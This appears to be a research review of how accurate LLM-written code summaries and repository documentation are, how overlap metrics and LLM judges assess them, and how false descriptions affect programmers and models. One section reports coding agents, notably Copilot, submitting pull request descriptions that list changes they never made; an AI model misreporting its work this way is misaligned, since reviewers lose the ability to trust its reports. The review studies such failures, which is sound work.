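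A summary of intended behaviour can still be useful. The summary of the broken `get_min` helps someone looking for where a project finds the smallest element, but it would mislead someone trying to work out why the program returns the wrong number. Intent also isn't always visible in the code. Kang and colleagues describe a method that sets the compression format for an archive. According to the generated comment, any format on a certain list is allowed, which fits the code, but the developer warns in a comment that only four of them work.

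### How much have newer models improved?

Khatib and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.2, using the same programs, edits and prompt:

| Kind of edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement removed, repeated or moved | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Operator changed | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Constant or parameter changed | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 edits | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 missed 22 edits, compared with 76 for GPT-4, an improvement too large to be due to chance. More than 48% of the GPT-5.2 summaries that reflected the edit also used words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". Readers of such a summary learn both what the code should do and what it does, which is more useful than either alone.

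A summary can pass the test without warning a developer about the bug. In one of GPT-4's passes, the edited merge sort checks for more than two elements instead of more than one, and the summary mentions a length "greater than 2". The judges could compare this with the summary of the original code, but a developer would have only the summary of the edited code and could easily miss that the function no longer sorts a list of two. Khatib and colleagues note that both models often mention an edit but describe the result as if it were intended.

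The researchers also suggest that the models may spot an edit because it departs from a well-known algorithm. If so, the improvement may be smaller for a company's own business rules, which have no standard version to compare with. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs on which GPT-4 had done worst. They expect it to do worse on those than on single functions, but better than GPT-4 did. In a small trial with one sample from each kind of program, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in the same ways as GPT-4.

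The 85.3% does not estimate how many summaries of ordinary code are accurate. Most working code does roughly what its names suggest, so a model that describes the intention will usually describe the behaviour correctly too. But the test checks only whether one change is visible in the summary, so a summary can pass and still contain other errors. The method needs no reference summaries, so a team could run it on its own code.

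### Documentation for whole repositories

Some tools now document an entire repository, meaning all the files of a project. The best known is DeepWiki, a commercial service that produces a wiki on a project's structure and features. To describe how the files work together, a model has to combine information from more places than it does when summarising a single function.

In *CodeWiki*, Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025) compared DeepWiki with their own system, CodeWiki, on seven open-source projects. They used three language models to turn each project's official documentation into a list of requirements. Three models, one of which had also worked on the requirements, then judged whether the generated pages met each one. DeepWiki scored 64.1% and CodeWiki 68.8%. Both did worse on the two projects in C and C++ than on the three in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. DeepWiki scored 56.4%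 on the first group and 68.7% on the second, and CodeWiki scored 53.2% and 79.1%. Each language had only one project, so the gap may have as much to do with the projects as with the languages.

These scores measure coverage. The judges compared the generated pages with the list of requirements, not with the code, so a page that explains a feature incorrectly could still get credit for including it.

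Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, come closer to measuring truth. They ran several tools on 20 Python repositories and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the source code supports each statement in the output. The last four tools in this table used GPT-5-mini to write the documentation:

| Tool | Documents | Statements supported by the code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWiki | 404 | 81.5% |
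| Claude Code (`/init` command) | 20 | 84.5% |
| CodeWiki | 80 | 84.7% |
| DocAgent | 3,198 | 89.8% |
| RepoAgent | 3,650 | 89.8% |
| MemDocAgent | 3,323 | 98.3% |

At DeepWiki's rate, a page with 50 statements would have about nine that the code doesn't support. Not all of these would be false. A statement about why a project exists may be true even though nothing in the code confirms it, and the judge, a language model, makes mistakes.

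The tools also write different kinds of documents. DocAgent and RepoAgent describe functions and classes one at a time, which makes it easier to stay close to the code than in an overview of a whole project. MemDocAgent, the researchers' own tool, writes both kinds. It also scores its drafts for consistency with the code and rewrites those that score too low. Its lead may therefore be partly due to revising against a test much like the one in the table, although a different model did the final scoring.

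Documentation of a whole repository can also contradict itself. Bae, Lee and colleagues took pairs of documents about parts of a project that depend on each other, and had the same judge look for conflicts. In the existing tools' documentation, an average of 13% of the pairs contradicted each other. At least one description in a conflicting pair must be wrong, but the judge doesn't have to decide which. The researchers blame the conflicts on the tools documenting each part separately without checking new pages against earlier ones. MemDocAgent makes that check, and its documentation had 75.5% fewer contradictions.

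Developers' reports are anecdotal, but they describe similar errors. In *AI-Generated Documentation(Deepwiki) + Julia*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, a developer who tried DeepWiki on the package StreamSampling.jl found the general description acceptable but the details "really wrong". *Important Consideration*, a post on the forum for the router operating system OpenWrt, lists errors that people had reported in DeepWiki pages, including wrong descriptions of configuration options and commands, and misleading information about which components depend on which.

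The OpenWrt post also warns that generated pages quickly go out of date. A statement that was true when written can become false when the code changes, and testing fresh output can't detect that. The maintainers may not correct the error, because anybody can have DeepWiki generate pages for a public project without their knowledge.

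## Can automatic scores tell a true summary from a false one?

The overlap metrics that most researchers report cannot reliably tell a true summary from a false one, and they sometimes score the false one higher. Suppose the correct reference summary for a function is "returns the smallest element in the heap". If one model writes "returns the largest element in the heap" and another writes "gives back the minimum value stored", BLEU gives the first summary, which is false, 0.49 and the second, which is true, 0.

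Six of the false summary's seven words also occur in the reference. So do four of its six two-word runs, two of its five three-word runs and one of its four four-word runs ("element in the heap"). Both texts are seven words long, so there is no brevity penalty:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\Big(\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\Big)^{1/4}=\Big(\frac{2}{35}\Big)^{1/4}\approx 0.49$$

The true summary shares only the word "the" with the reference. It has no matching run of two or more words, so its overall score is zero. With the common correction that adds 1 to the numerator and denominator for the longer runs, the false summary scores 0.59 and the true one 0.16. ROUGE-L gives the false summary 0.86 and the true one 0.15.

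*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces Google's guide to interpreting BLEU scores. A score of 40–50 (out of 100) indicates "high quality translations", and anything under 10 is "almost useless". The guide was meant for machine translation, but readers who applied it here would rank the false summary above the true one.

A true summary gains little by staying closer to the reference's wording. "Returns the minimum element in the heap" scores 0.49, the same as the false version, because each differs from the reference by one word in the same place. BLEU does not distinguish synonyms from opposites. METEOR gives credit for synonyms, so it may rank the true version higher, but the false version still scores 0.84 by the formula given earlier.

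An outdated reference can make a false summary score higher than a true one. If a programmer changes the function to return the largest element and forgets to update the comment, "returns the smallest element in the heap" becomes false but scores a perfect 1, while the correct description scores 0.49. An overlap metric would similarly give a high score to GPT-4's mistake about the edited `get_min` method.

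There is some evidence that poor references make metrics less reliable. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, compared several kinds of metric with human ratings of whether a summary contains the important information. All of them did about equally well when the reference was of medium or high quality. When it was poor, only the language models that were also given the code maintained their performance.

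### What did the human raters judge?

Overlap metrics are still the usual choice. Farjana and colleagues reviewed 29 studies and found that 22 used at least one overlap metric, while only three used a metric based on embeddings or learned similarity. Fourteen used people or a language model to judge the summaries.

Researchers used these metrics on code for years before anyone checked them properly. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) collected ratings from 226 people and found that a lead of less than 2 points for one system over another doesn't guarantee better summaries. For leads of 2 to 5 points, METEOR was a highly reliable guide to which system people preferred, but BLEU calculated over a whole test set was not. Many papers had claimed progress based on smaller differences.

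The raters scored how concise and fluent each summary was, whether it lacked information needed to understand the code, and its overall quality. A false statement would presumably lower some of these ratings, but nobody asked them directly whether the summary was true. The raters also disagreed a lot. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.2 for the content ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

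Shi and colleagues scored the same summaries with six versions of BLEU, and the results for one early system, Deepcom, ranged from 12.1 to 40.2. The choice of version could also change which of two systems scored higher. Bugs caused some of the differences. One set of summaries scored 36.5, 42.4 or 28.4 depending on which release of a popular language toolkit was used, and the team had to correct the toolkit's code.

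Five people then rated 300 summaries from 0 to 4 for how similar in meaning each was to its reference. The best version of BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.75 with these ratings for single summaries. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the metric and the raters ordered the summaries identically, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.) This correlation doesn't show that BLEU can tell true summaries from false ones, because a summary that repeated a mistake in its reference would have deserved a 4.

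Hu, Chen and colleagues, in *Correlating Automated and Human Evaluation of Code Documentation Generation Quality*, gave raters the code as well. Their 24 raters, most of them professional developers, scored six qualities, including how useful a comment was and how much it helped them understand the code. The raters' rankings differed from those of the automatic metrics. METEOR came closest to the raters' scores, with a correlation of about 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between raters.

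One generated comment in the study had a ROUGE-L of 66%, largely because it shared the phrase "attempts to transition the entry from" with the reference, but all six developers who rated it found it minimally useful. The raters found a generated commit message (a note describing a change to the code) very helpful, although its BLEU score was only 7%.

### Similarity and accuracy

Robinson and Kummerfeld's results make it possible to separate similarity from accuracy, because one of their datasets has ratings of both. In that dataset, which Haque and colleagues published in 2022, 30 professional Java developers rated whether each summary was accurate, and then how similar it was to another summary of the same code. The table gives rank correlations with both ratings, and with the overall quality ratings that Roy and colleagues collected:

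| Metric | Similarity | Accuracy | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| SentenceBERT (embeddings) | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Voyage-code-3 (embeddings) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| SIDE | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with reference | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3 Opus, without reference | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

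METEOR correlates well with people's ratings of similarity but much less with their ratings of accuracy. Claude, used here as an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), does better on accuracy than on similarity. When it isn't shown the reference summary, its scores have the highest correlation with accuracy in the table, at 0.69. Overlap metrics such as METEOR will therefore look better in a study that asks people about similarity than in one that asks about accuracy.

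The comparison may slightly favour Claude. The researchers asked it whether the summary was accurate, using almost the same words as the question the developers answered. They also chose the prompt by testing variations on Claude, though with another dataset.

BLEU's 0.33 for accuracy is low but clearly above zero. The generated summaries in this dataset came from a single 2019 neural network, and models of that period often got the subject of a function wrong. A summary about the wrong subject shares few words with the reference, so an overlap metric can detect the error. Current language models seldom make this error, and their false statements mostly concern the right function and use the right vocabulary.

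### Checking each sentence against the code

*ReFEree*, the April 2026 paper whose error categories appeared in the previous section, proposes a score designed for factual consistency. Bae and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. A program parses the whole project and maps how its functions, classes and variables depend on each other.
2. For each of these that the code uses, the program looks up the definition. If it belongs to an outside library, the program looks up the library's documentation instead.
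3. The summary is split into sentences. A language model checks each sentence separately for each of the four kinds of error: name, type, functionality and unsupported context.
4. The score is the share of these checks that found no error.

As a formula, for a summary D made up of sentences S, and the four kinds of error C:

$$\mathrm{Score}=\frac{1}{4\,|D|}\sum_{S\in D}\;\sum_{C=1}^{4} f(S,C)$$

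Here f is 1 if the model finds no error of kind C in the sentence, and 0 if it finds one. Suppose a summary has five sentences, and one gives the wrong return type and misdescribes what the function does. Two of the 20 checks fail, so the score is 0.90.

The published example is a Python function, `convert_to_idn`, which converts the host name in a web address and returns the whole address as text. The generated summary describes it as returning a list of the address's parts, names the wrong library function and adds an unsupported remark about web crawlers. Human reviewers gave the summary the equivalent of 0.60, compared with 0.55 from ReFEree, 0.81 from BERTScore and 0.18 from ROUGE-L.

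ROUGE-L is lower than the human score here because a long description shares little wording with a short reference, not because it detected the errors. Bae and colleagues found that even accurate summaries get low ROUGE-L scores for this reason. BERTScore tends to be high whether or not the summary is accurate.

To test the metrics, the researchers had ChatGPT summarise 1,825 Python and 230 Java functions, most of which depend on other code in their projects. Each summary received a human-checked rating for factual consistency from 1 to 5. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with these ratings, averaged over three standard correlation measures:

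| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.017 | 0.068 |
| METEOR | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| BERTScore | 0.005 | 0.150 |
| SentenceBERT (cosine) | 0.044 | 0.256 |
| SIDE | −0.054 | 0.025 |
| Plain LLM judge | 0.396 | 0.355 |
| CODERPE | 0.392 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| ReFEree without project information | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

On Python, the overlap metrics are almost useless for this purpose. The LLM judges, all using GPT-4.1-mini, do far better. The plain judge gives the whole summary a mark from 1 to 5. G-Eval does the same, but its prompt adds a definition of consistency and a list of steps to follow. Wu and colleagues' CODERPE tells the model to act as a code reviewer. In this test its prompt was otherwise almost the same as G-Eval's, and the role made no real difference in either language. Robinson and Kummerfeld also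 found that it hardly mattered whether they told Claude to be a software engineer, told it to be a professor or gave it no role.

Much of ReFEree's lead over G-Eval comes from the project information. When the researchers gave G-Eval the same project definitions, its correlations rose to 0.418 and 0.463. The rest of ReFEree's method adds 0.041 on Python and 0.017 on Java, and the Java figure comes from only 230 summaries. ReFEree's scores also changed much less than G-Eval's when the prompt was reworded, particularly on Java.

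The extra checks make ReFEree slower and more expensive than G-Eval, at about 10 seconds and 0.4 cents per summary compared with about one second and 0.02 cents. But they show a developer which sentence is probably wrong and how, which a mark out of five can't do.

The individual checks are right about 93% of the time, yet the score's correlation with the ratings is below 0.5. One likely reason is that the score counts every failed check equally, whereas the 1-to-5 ratings also consider whether an error would mislead a reader, so even perfect checks would not reproduce the ratings exactly. The checks are also less reliable on complex code. Checks on what the code does are wrong 2.6% of the time for functions with no dependencies and 10.6% for functions with more than ten.

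Averaging can also hide a serious error. If a ten-sentence summary has one false sentence that fails a single check, it scores 39/40, or 0.975. The developers' own docstrings, which human reviewers considered almost perfectly accurate, averaged 0.938 in a separate test. A team that accepted everything above 0.95 would accept the false summary and reject many good docstrings, so the list of failed checks is more useful than the score.

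### Why does SIDE do so badly?

SIDE, published by Mastropaolo and colleagues in 2024, is the only metric in these comparisons trained specifically to judge code summaries. It compares a summary directly with the code, without a reference summary, using a model trained by contrastive learning to distinguish suitable summaries from unsuitable ones. Its correlation with factual ratings in the ReFEree test is about zero, and the faulty summary of `convert_to_idn` scores 0.85.

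Bae and colleagues point out that SIDE was trained on short summaries, so it performs poorly on long ones that cover several functions. Another reason may be that its training, like a search model's, taught it to recognise descriptions of the right function but not to detect false details in them.

SIDE does better on other tests. In a dataset where people rated how well a summary explained why a method exists in its project, SIDE had the highest correlation of any metric, 0.45, while METEOR's was slightly negative. But SIDE's results also vary with the programming language. In another dataset that Robinson and Kummerfeld used, its correlation with adequacy ratings was 0.26 for Java and 0.10 for Python, probably because its developers trained it only on Java. SIDE may be a reasonable measure of whether a short Java comment suits its method, but no good evidence shows that it can detect false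 statements.

### A benchmark of planted errors

An important weakness of the ReFEree comparison is that Bae and colleagues told ChatGPT to include at least one false sentence in every summary. They did this because the 384 errors that reviewers had found in the 300 ordinary summaries were spread too unevenly over the four categories to test each category properly.

As a result, only 65 of the benchmark's 2,055 summaries received the top rating for accuracy. The correlations therefore mostly measure how well a method can tell a slightly wrong summary from a very wrong one. A method's performance on that task could differ greatly from its ability to tell a true summary from a false one.

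The test also favours ReFEree. The instructions to ChatGPT described the same four kinds of error that ReFEree checks for, so other kinds would be rare. Natural errors can also be harder to spot than planted ones. One summary has a planted reference to a method called `isNullOrEmpty`, followed by a note that this is "actually not a real method", so a judge hardly needs to read the code to catch the error.

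The ratings may favour language models in general. ChatGPT proposed each rating before three people accepted or changed it, and people are often drawn towards a suggested answer. To check for this, the researchers had people rate some summaries from scratch. These ratings matched the ChatGPT-assisted ones 89.5% of the time and never differed by more than one point, so the problem is probably small.

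The overlap metrics were tested on the same summaries as the LLM judges, and the gap between the two is much too large for these flaws to explain. The `heap` example also shows why overlap metrics would fail on natural errors too. The gap between ReFEree and the other LLM judges is small enough that the flaws might explain it.

Bae and colleagues ran one test without planted errors, on 183 developer-written docstrings. Human reviewers rated their factual consistency at 4.94 out of 5 on average, while G-Eval's average was 3.04. Correlations mean little when nearly all the human ratings are the same, but the averages show that G-Eval gave low scores to summaries that people considered accurate. This is probably because docstrings are short and G-Eval's instructions also include checking whether the summary captures the code's main functionality and logic. ReFEree's average, 0.94 out of 1, was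 much closer to the human one.

### Why do studies of LLM judges disagree?

Several studies report that LLM judges agree closely with people. Farjana and colleagues describe a comparison by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-4's ratings matched those of 15 human evaluators better than any automatic metric it tested. They also list a study of documentation for whole projects, in which ratings by GPT-5 and Claude 4 correlated with human ratings at 0.59 to 0.84. But when Maharaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the factual errors in explanations of Java methods, it did worse than accepting every explanation would have.

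Part of the explanation is the choice of model. Crupi and colleagues had nine people rate 1,163 summaries of long Java and Python functions, with three ratings per summary. They then had five language models rate the same summaries. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between each model and the median human rating, with the agreement among the people themselves in the last row:

| Judge | Content adequacy (Java / Python) | Conciseness (Java / Python) | Fluency and clarity (Java / Python) |
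|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.40 / −0.10 | −0.02 / 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 / 0.17 | −0.23 / −0.37 | 0.41 / 0.25 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.29 / 0.44 |
| Human raters | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.56 |

GPT-4-turbo's ratings of content adequacy for Python summaries agree with people's ratings almost as well as people's ratings agree with each other. The CodeLlama models' ratings don't agree with people's at all, and the two smaller models gave nearly every Java summary a 4 for content adequacy. Bae and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. G-Eval's correlation on Python fell from 0.400 to 0.145, a much larger change than any improvement in method produced.

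A judge's correlation with human ratings also depends on which summaries it scores. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, the average human rating for content adequacy in Java ranged from 2.9 for CodeLlama 7B to 4.7 for GPT-4. When some summaries are poor and others excellent, a judge can agree with people just by recognising the poor ones. In the ReFEree benchmark, one model wrote all the summaries and nearly all contain errors, so the differences are smaller and a judge has to find the errors to rank the summaries correctly. The correlations from the two studies can't be compared directly for this reason, and because they use different statistics.

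But the biggest difference is probably in what the raters were asked to judge. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, content adequacy is how much of the information in the code a summary covers. A summary can cover everything important and still include a false statement. It can also be entirely true and leave most things out, as developers' own summaries often do. The raters in this study gave developers' summaries an average of 3.0 out of 5 for content adequacy in Java, whereas the docstrings in Bae and colleagues' test got 4.94 for factual consistency. The two studies used different functions, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

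Crupi and colleagues also gave the same judges a description and a piece of code, asked whether the code correctly implemented the description, and compared the answers with test results. Checking whether a summary is true requires much the same comparison between description and code. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the tests was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, on a scale where 0 is chance. It accepted half of the faulty Java functions as correct.

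These results probably understate how well it would judge summaries, because some of the descriptions were ambiguous and some functions failed because of project code that the model couldn't see. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers took functions that GPT-4-turbo had rightly accepted, planted a bug in each, and asked again. It rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But it also rejected 21% of Java functions and 36% of Python functions that had only harmless changes, such as a renamed variable. If it judged summaries the same way, it would catch many false ones but also reject many true ones.

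A model asked to judge one quality of a summary may base its rating on another. Robinson and Kummerfeld had Claude rate accuracy, completeness and conciseness separately, and the three sets of ratings had nearly the same correlations with human ratings. Claude's responses about conciseness sometimes described a summary as incorrect. The wording of the prompt also affects the ratings. Ratings based on the statement that a summary is accurate had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of adequacy, but the correlation was 0.16 when the statement used "inaccurate" instead.

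All of these judges except GPT-5 and Claude 4 are now well behind the best models. GPT-5.2's summaries reflected far more planted edits than GPT-4's did, so a current model would probably be better at judging whether a summary is true. The test would be harder, though, if current models also wrote the summaries, because they make fewer obvious mistakes.

### Do judges prefer their own summaries?

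If a model favours its own summaries, a comparison that uses it as the judge will be unfair. Crupi and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the human rating from the model's rating, and found no sign of self-preference. For content adequacy in Java, GPT-4-turbo overrated its own summaries by 0.13 points on average, those written by people by 0.29 and those of CodeLlama 7B by 0.63.

This test could easily miss a real preference. People rated GPT-4's summaries 4.68 out of 5 on average, so the judge could overrate them by at most 0.32 points on average. It could overrate CodeLlama 7B's summaries, which averaged 2.88, by up to 2.12 points.

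Robinson and Kummerfeld are more worried about self-preference, and because of this risk they recommend using an LLM judge together with an embedding-based metric. They had Claude 3 Opus rate summaries by Claude 3.5, a later model from the same company, and it gave 92.7% of them the highest possible mark. But nobody rated the same summaries by hand, so the high marks may have been deserved. GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency, ranking the systems based on GPT-4 last. They also found almost no link between a summary's length and the judge's mark, although LLM judges often favour long answers in other fields.

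A judge model that shows no favouritism can still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary. Robinson and Kummerfeld cite an argument by Deutsch and colleagues (2022) that a metric without references in effect generates its own, so it is limited by what its model could have written. If a misleading function name causes a model to describe the code wrongly, the same name may cause the judge to approve the description. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence that the summary is true. An accurate human-written reference could expose the mistake, but adding a reference made no significant difference to Claude's correlation with human ratings. References in these datasets are often poor, and most summaries don't contain an error that only a reference would reveal, so the overall result doesn't show how much a good reference would help when a summary does contain one.

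## How do wrong results affect the developers and coding agents that use them?

In the most relevant experiment to date, programmers who checked plausible but wrong descriptions of code missed about half of them. Coding agents given outdated information usually still finish their task, but they may waste effort or copy the outdated practice into new code. The experiments cover summaries, comments and instructions much better than search results.

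### An early test of comprehension

*A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people understand code as well with generated summaries as with human-written ones. Of the 45 participants, 35 were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and developers with less than five years' professional experience. Each person saw ten Java methods, each randomly paired with either a programmer's comment or a summary from a 2019 neural network. Participants answered three open questions per method, such as what would happen if a certain value changed, and four raters marked the answers from 1 to 5.

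Participants' answers scored an average of 3.52 with human summaries and 3.40 with generated ones, a small but statistically significant difference. There was no clear difference in the time they took. Their ratings of how helpful each summary was also didn't differ clearly between human and generated summaries, and had no relation to how well they answered (a correlation of −0.02).

BLEU and ROUGE predicted the marks little better, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.15. The abstract describes this as no correlation, while the results section describes it as very weak but significant. In one example, the human comment was "begin UML doc" and the generated summary was "copy the contents of this entry into another". The summary describes the method correctly, but its BLEU score is 0.

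Participants also wrote a missing method for a partly finished class. One class stored a graph's connections in a table called an adjacency matrix. The generated summaries for this task didn't mention the matrix, and 20% of participants given them used it, compared with 75% of those given human-written summaries. The groups were small, and Stapleton and colleagues report no significant results from the writing tasks.

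This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The network sometimes produced garbled text, such as "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the", which current models don't do. The analysis doesn't separate false summaries from vague ones, and no group worked without summaries, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong summary is worse than none.

### How often do people notice a wrong description?

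Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well programmers judge assertions, a task similar to checking a summary. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a series of functions with assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants assumed each function was correct and judged whether the assertion described it correctly.

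Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases and was no lower when they were mistaken. Neither programming experience nor experience with language models predicted who did better.

The hardest case was a function called `common`, which returns a sorted list of the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. The wrong assertion keeps duplicates from the first list. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the assertion requires `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of participants spotted the error, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

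Participants took 123 seconds on average to spot a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. For correct assertions, they took about the same time whether or not they judged them correctly. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the docstring or comment first and then looked at the code to confirm it. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a specific input on which it would fail, often to confirm a suspicion.

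Checking at this level of accuracy removes few errors. Suppose one assertion in five is wrong. Reviewers who accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the wrong ones end up with

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.51}{0.2\times 0.51+0.8\times 0.74}\approx 0.15$$

so about 15% of what they accept is still wrong, down from 20%. They also reject about a quarter of the correct assertions. These rates may not carry over to summaries, which are easier to read than assertions but also less precise.

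Some assertions came with a plain-language comment, which didn't improve participants' accuracy even when it matched the assertion exactly. Comments that left out a condition were harmful. With these, participants judged 54% of the assertions correctly, compared with 63% without a comment, and were more confident (4.25 against 3.99). The drop in accuracy is statistically significant only when compared with exact comments, and Kaufman and colleagues didn't correct for testing several kinds of comment, so the result needs replicating. They found no significant harm from comments that were outright wrong. People may notice those more easily, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

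The experiment ended with the judgement, so it doesn't show what programmers do after accepting a false description. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured how much of an AI-written solution 173 programmers adopted after they had tried the problem alone. They varied whether the solution had comments, but not whether the comments were true. Including comments significantly affected how much of the solution people adopted, whatever their expertise.

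### Pull requests with false descriptions

There is some evidence from real projects about the descriptions that coding agents write for their own changes. An agent submits a change as a pull request, with a description for the people who decide whether to accept it. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 of these pull requests and flagged 406 (1.7%) whose descriptions matched the change poorly. Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. Accepted requests took an average of 56 hours if they were flagged and 16 hours if they were not.

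GitHub Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance rates between flagged requests and the rest, so the gap alone does not show that reviewers notice false descriptions and reject them. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those 234. Excluding Copilot's requests, the published figures give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged requests and 83% for the rest.

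Many of the Copilot requests may have been unfinished. In 74% of Copilot's mismatches, the description listed changes that the agent hadn't made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". A project would reject an empty request even if its description were accurate. Flagged requests also received fewer reviews and comments, which suggests abandoned work more than careful checking.

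The association with lower acceptance remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. However, their detector uses simple checks, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changed test files, and doesn't compare meanings. In a hand-checked sample, about a quarter of the requests it flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed 45% of the clear mismatches.

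### Do more bugs follow when comments contradict the code?

Bae and colleagues warn in *ReFEree* that inaccurate summaries can delay debugging and raise maintenance costs. They cite earlier research for this and don't measure either effect. The research behind such warnings is mostly about human-written comments that have gone out of date.

The most detailed recent study is by Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*. From eight Java projects, they sampled commits (saved sets of changes) that had introduced bugs and an equal number that hadn't. They compared each with versions of the code from the previous seven days and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the comment on each changed method still matched the code. The odds ratio compares the odds that a mismatched method belongs to a bug-introducing commit with the same odds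 for a matching one:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{5067/3313}{34183/33962}\approx 1.52$$

About 60% of the mismatched methods were in bug-introducing commits, compared with 50% of the matching ones, so the mismatched methods were 1.2 times as likely to be in such a commit. Radmanesh and colleagues overstate this result when they describe inconsistent changes as about 1.5 times more likely to lead to a bug, because 1.5 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Over a 14-day window, the odds ratio fell to 1.14.

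The seven-day ratio was above 1 in seven of the eight projects. (One project's reported ratio of 2.44 is correct, although its printed counts give 0.24. The column total shows that the count printed as 250 should be 25.) A separate table of overall totals has different counts, which give a ratio of 1.42.

These figures don't show that misleading comments cause bugs. The researchers checked each comment against the code as it stood in the bug-introducing commit, and a bug can create the mismatch. For example, if a programmer accidentally reverses a comparison sign in a function that returns the largest number in a list, a comment that correctly described the function becomes false. Large or rushed changes could also produce both bugs and neglected comments, and the analysis doesn't control for the size of a change.

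Earlier research, which Radmanesh and colleagues summarise, has the same difficulty. Tan and colleagues (2007) searched four large code bases, including Linux and Mozilla, for comments about locking and function calls that contradicted the code. They found 60 cases, of which 33 were bugs in the code and 27 were bad comments. Ibrahim and colleagues (2012) found that data on whether programmers update comments along with code improved predictions of future bugs in three projects, but they counted edits without checking whether the comments were true.

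The best evidence that misleading comments can cause bugs comes from individual cases. For example, Tan and colleagues traced new bugs in later versions of Mozilla to two outdated comments. Such cases don't show how often this happens.

### What happens to a language model that reads a wrong comment?

Comments usually help models. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that a model trained on commented code reproduced the correct fix exactly for 9.8% of bugs when the test code had comments and 2.8% when it didn't. A model that has learned to use comments is also likely to use false ones.

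*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm by inserting misleading text into short Python programs, without changing what the programs did, and having 17 models predict their output. The first column of the table gives the average fall in accuracy when the models answered directly. The other two give the fall as a share of each model's original accuracy, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning.

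| Misleading text | Fall in points, direct | Relative fall, direct | Relative fall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that contradict the code | 13.5 | 24% | 15% |
| Printed messages that contradict the code | 13.3 | 24% | 20% |
| A plausible but wrong hint about the result | 11.1 | 20% | 6% |

Working through the program step by step helps because the model has to follow what each line does. It helps most with the wrong hint, the kind of text most like a false summary.

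Telling models to ignore comments made almost no difference when they answered directly. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step, the instruction raised its accuracy on the longer programs with misleading comments from 70% to 82%, still below the 92% it scored on the original programs.

Models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did better. On the longer programs, a wrong hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by less than one point, but it lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, by 28 points. In one case, QwQ-32B worked out the correct output, then rechecked it because of the hint and filled its answer with thousands of repetitions of "Hmm". All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the effect is probably a different size in current models.

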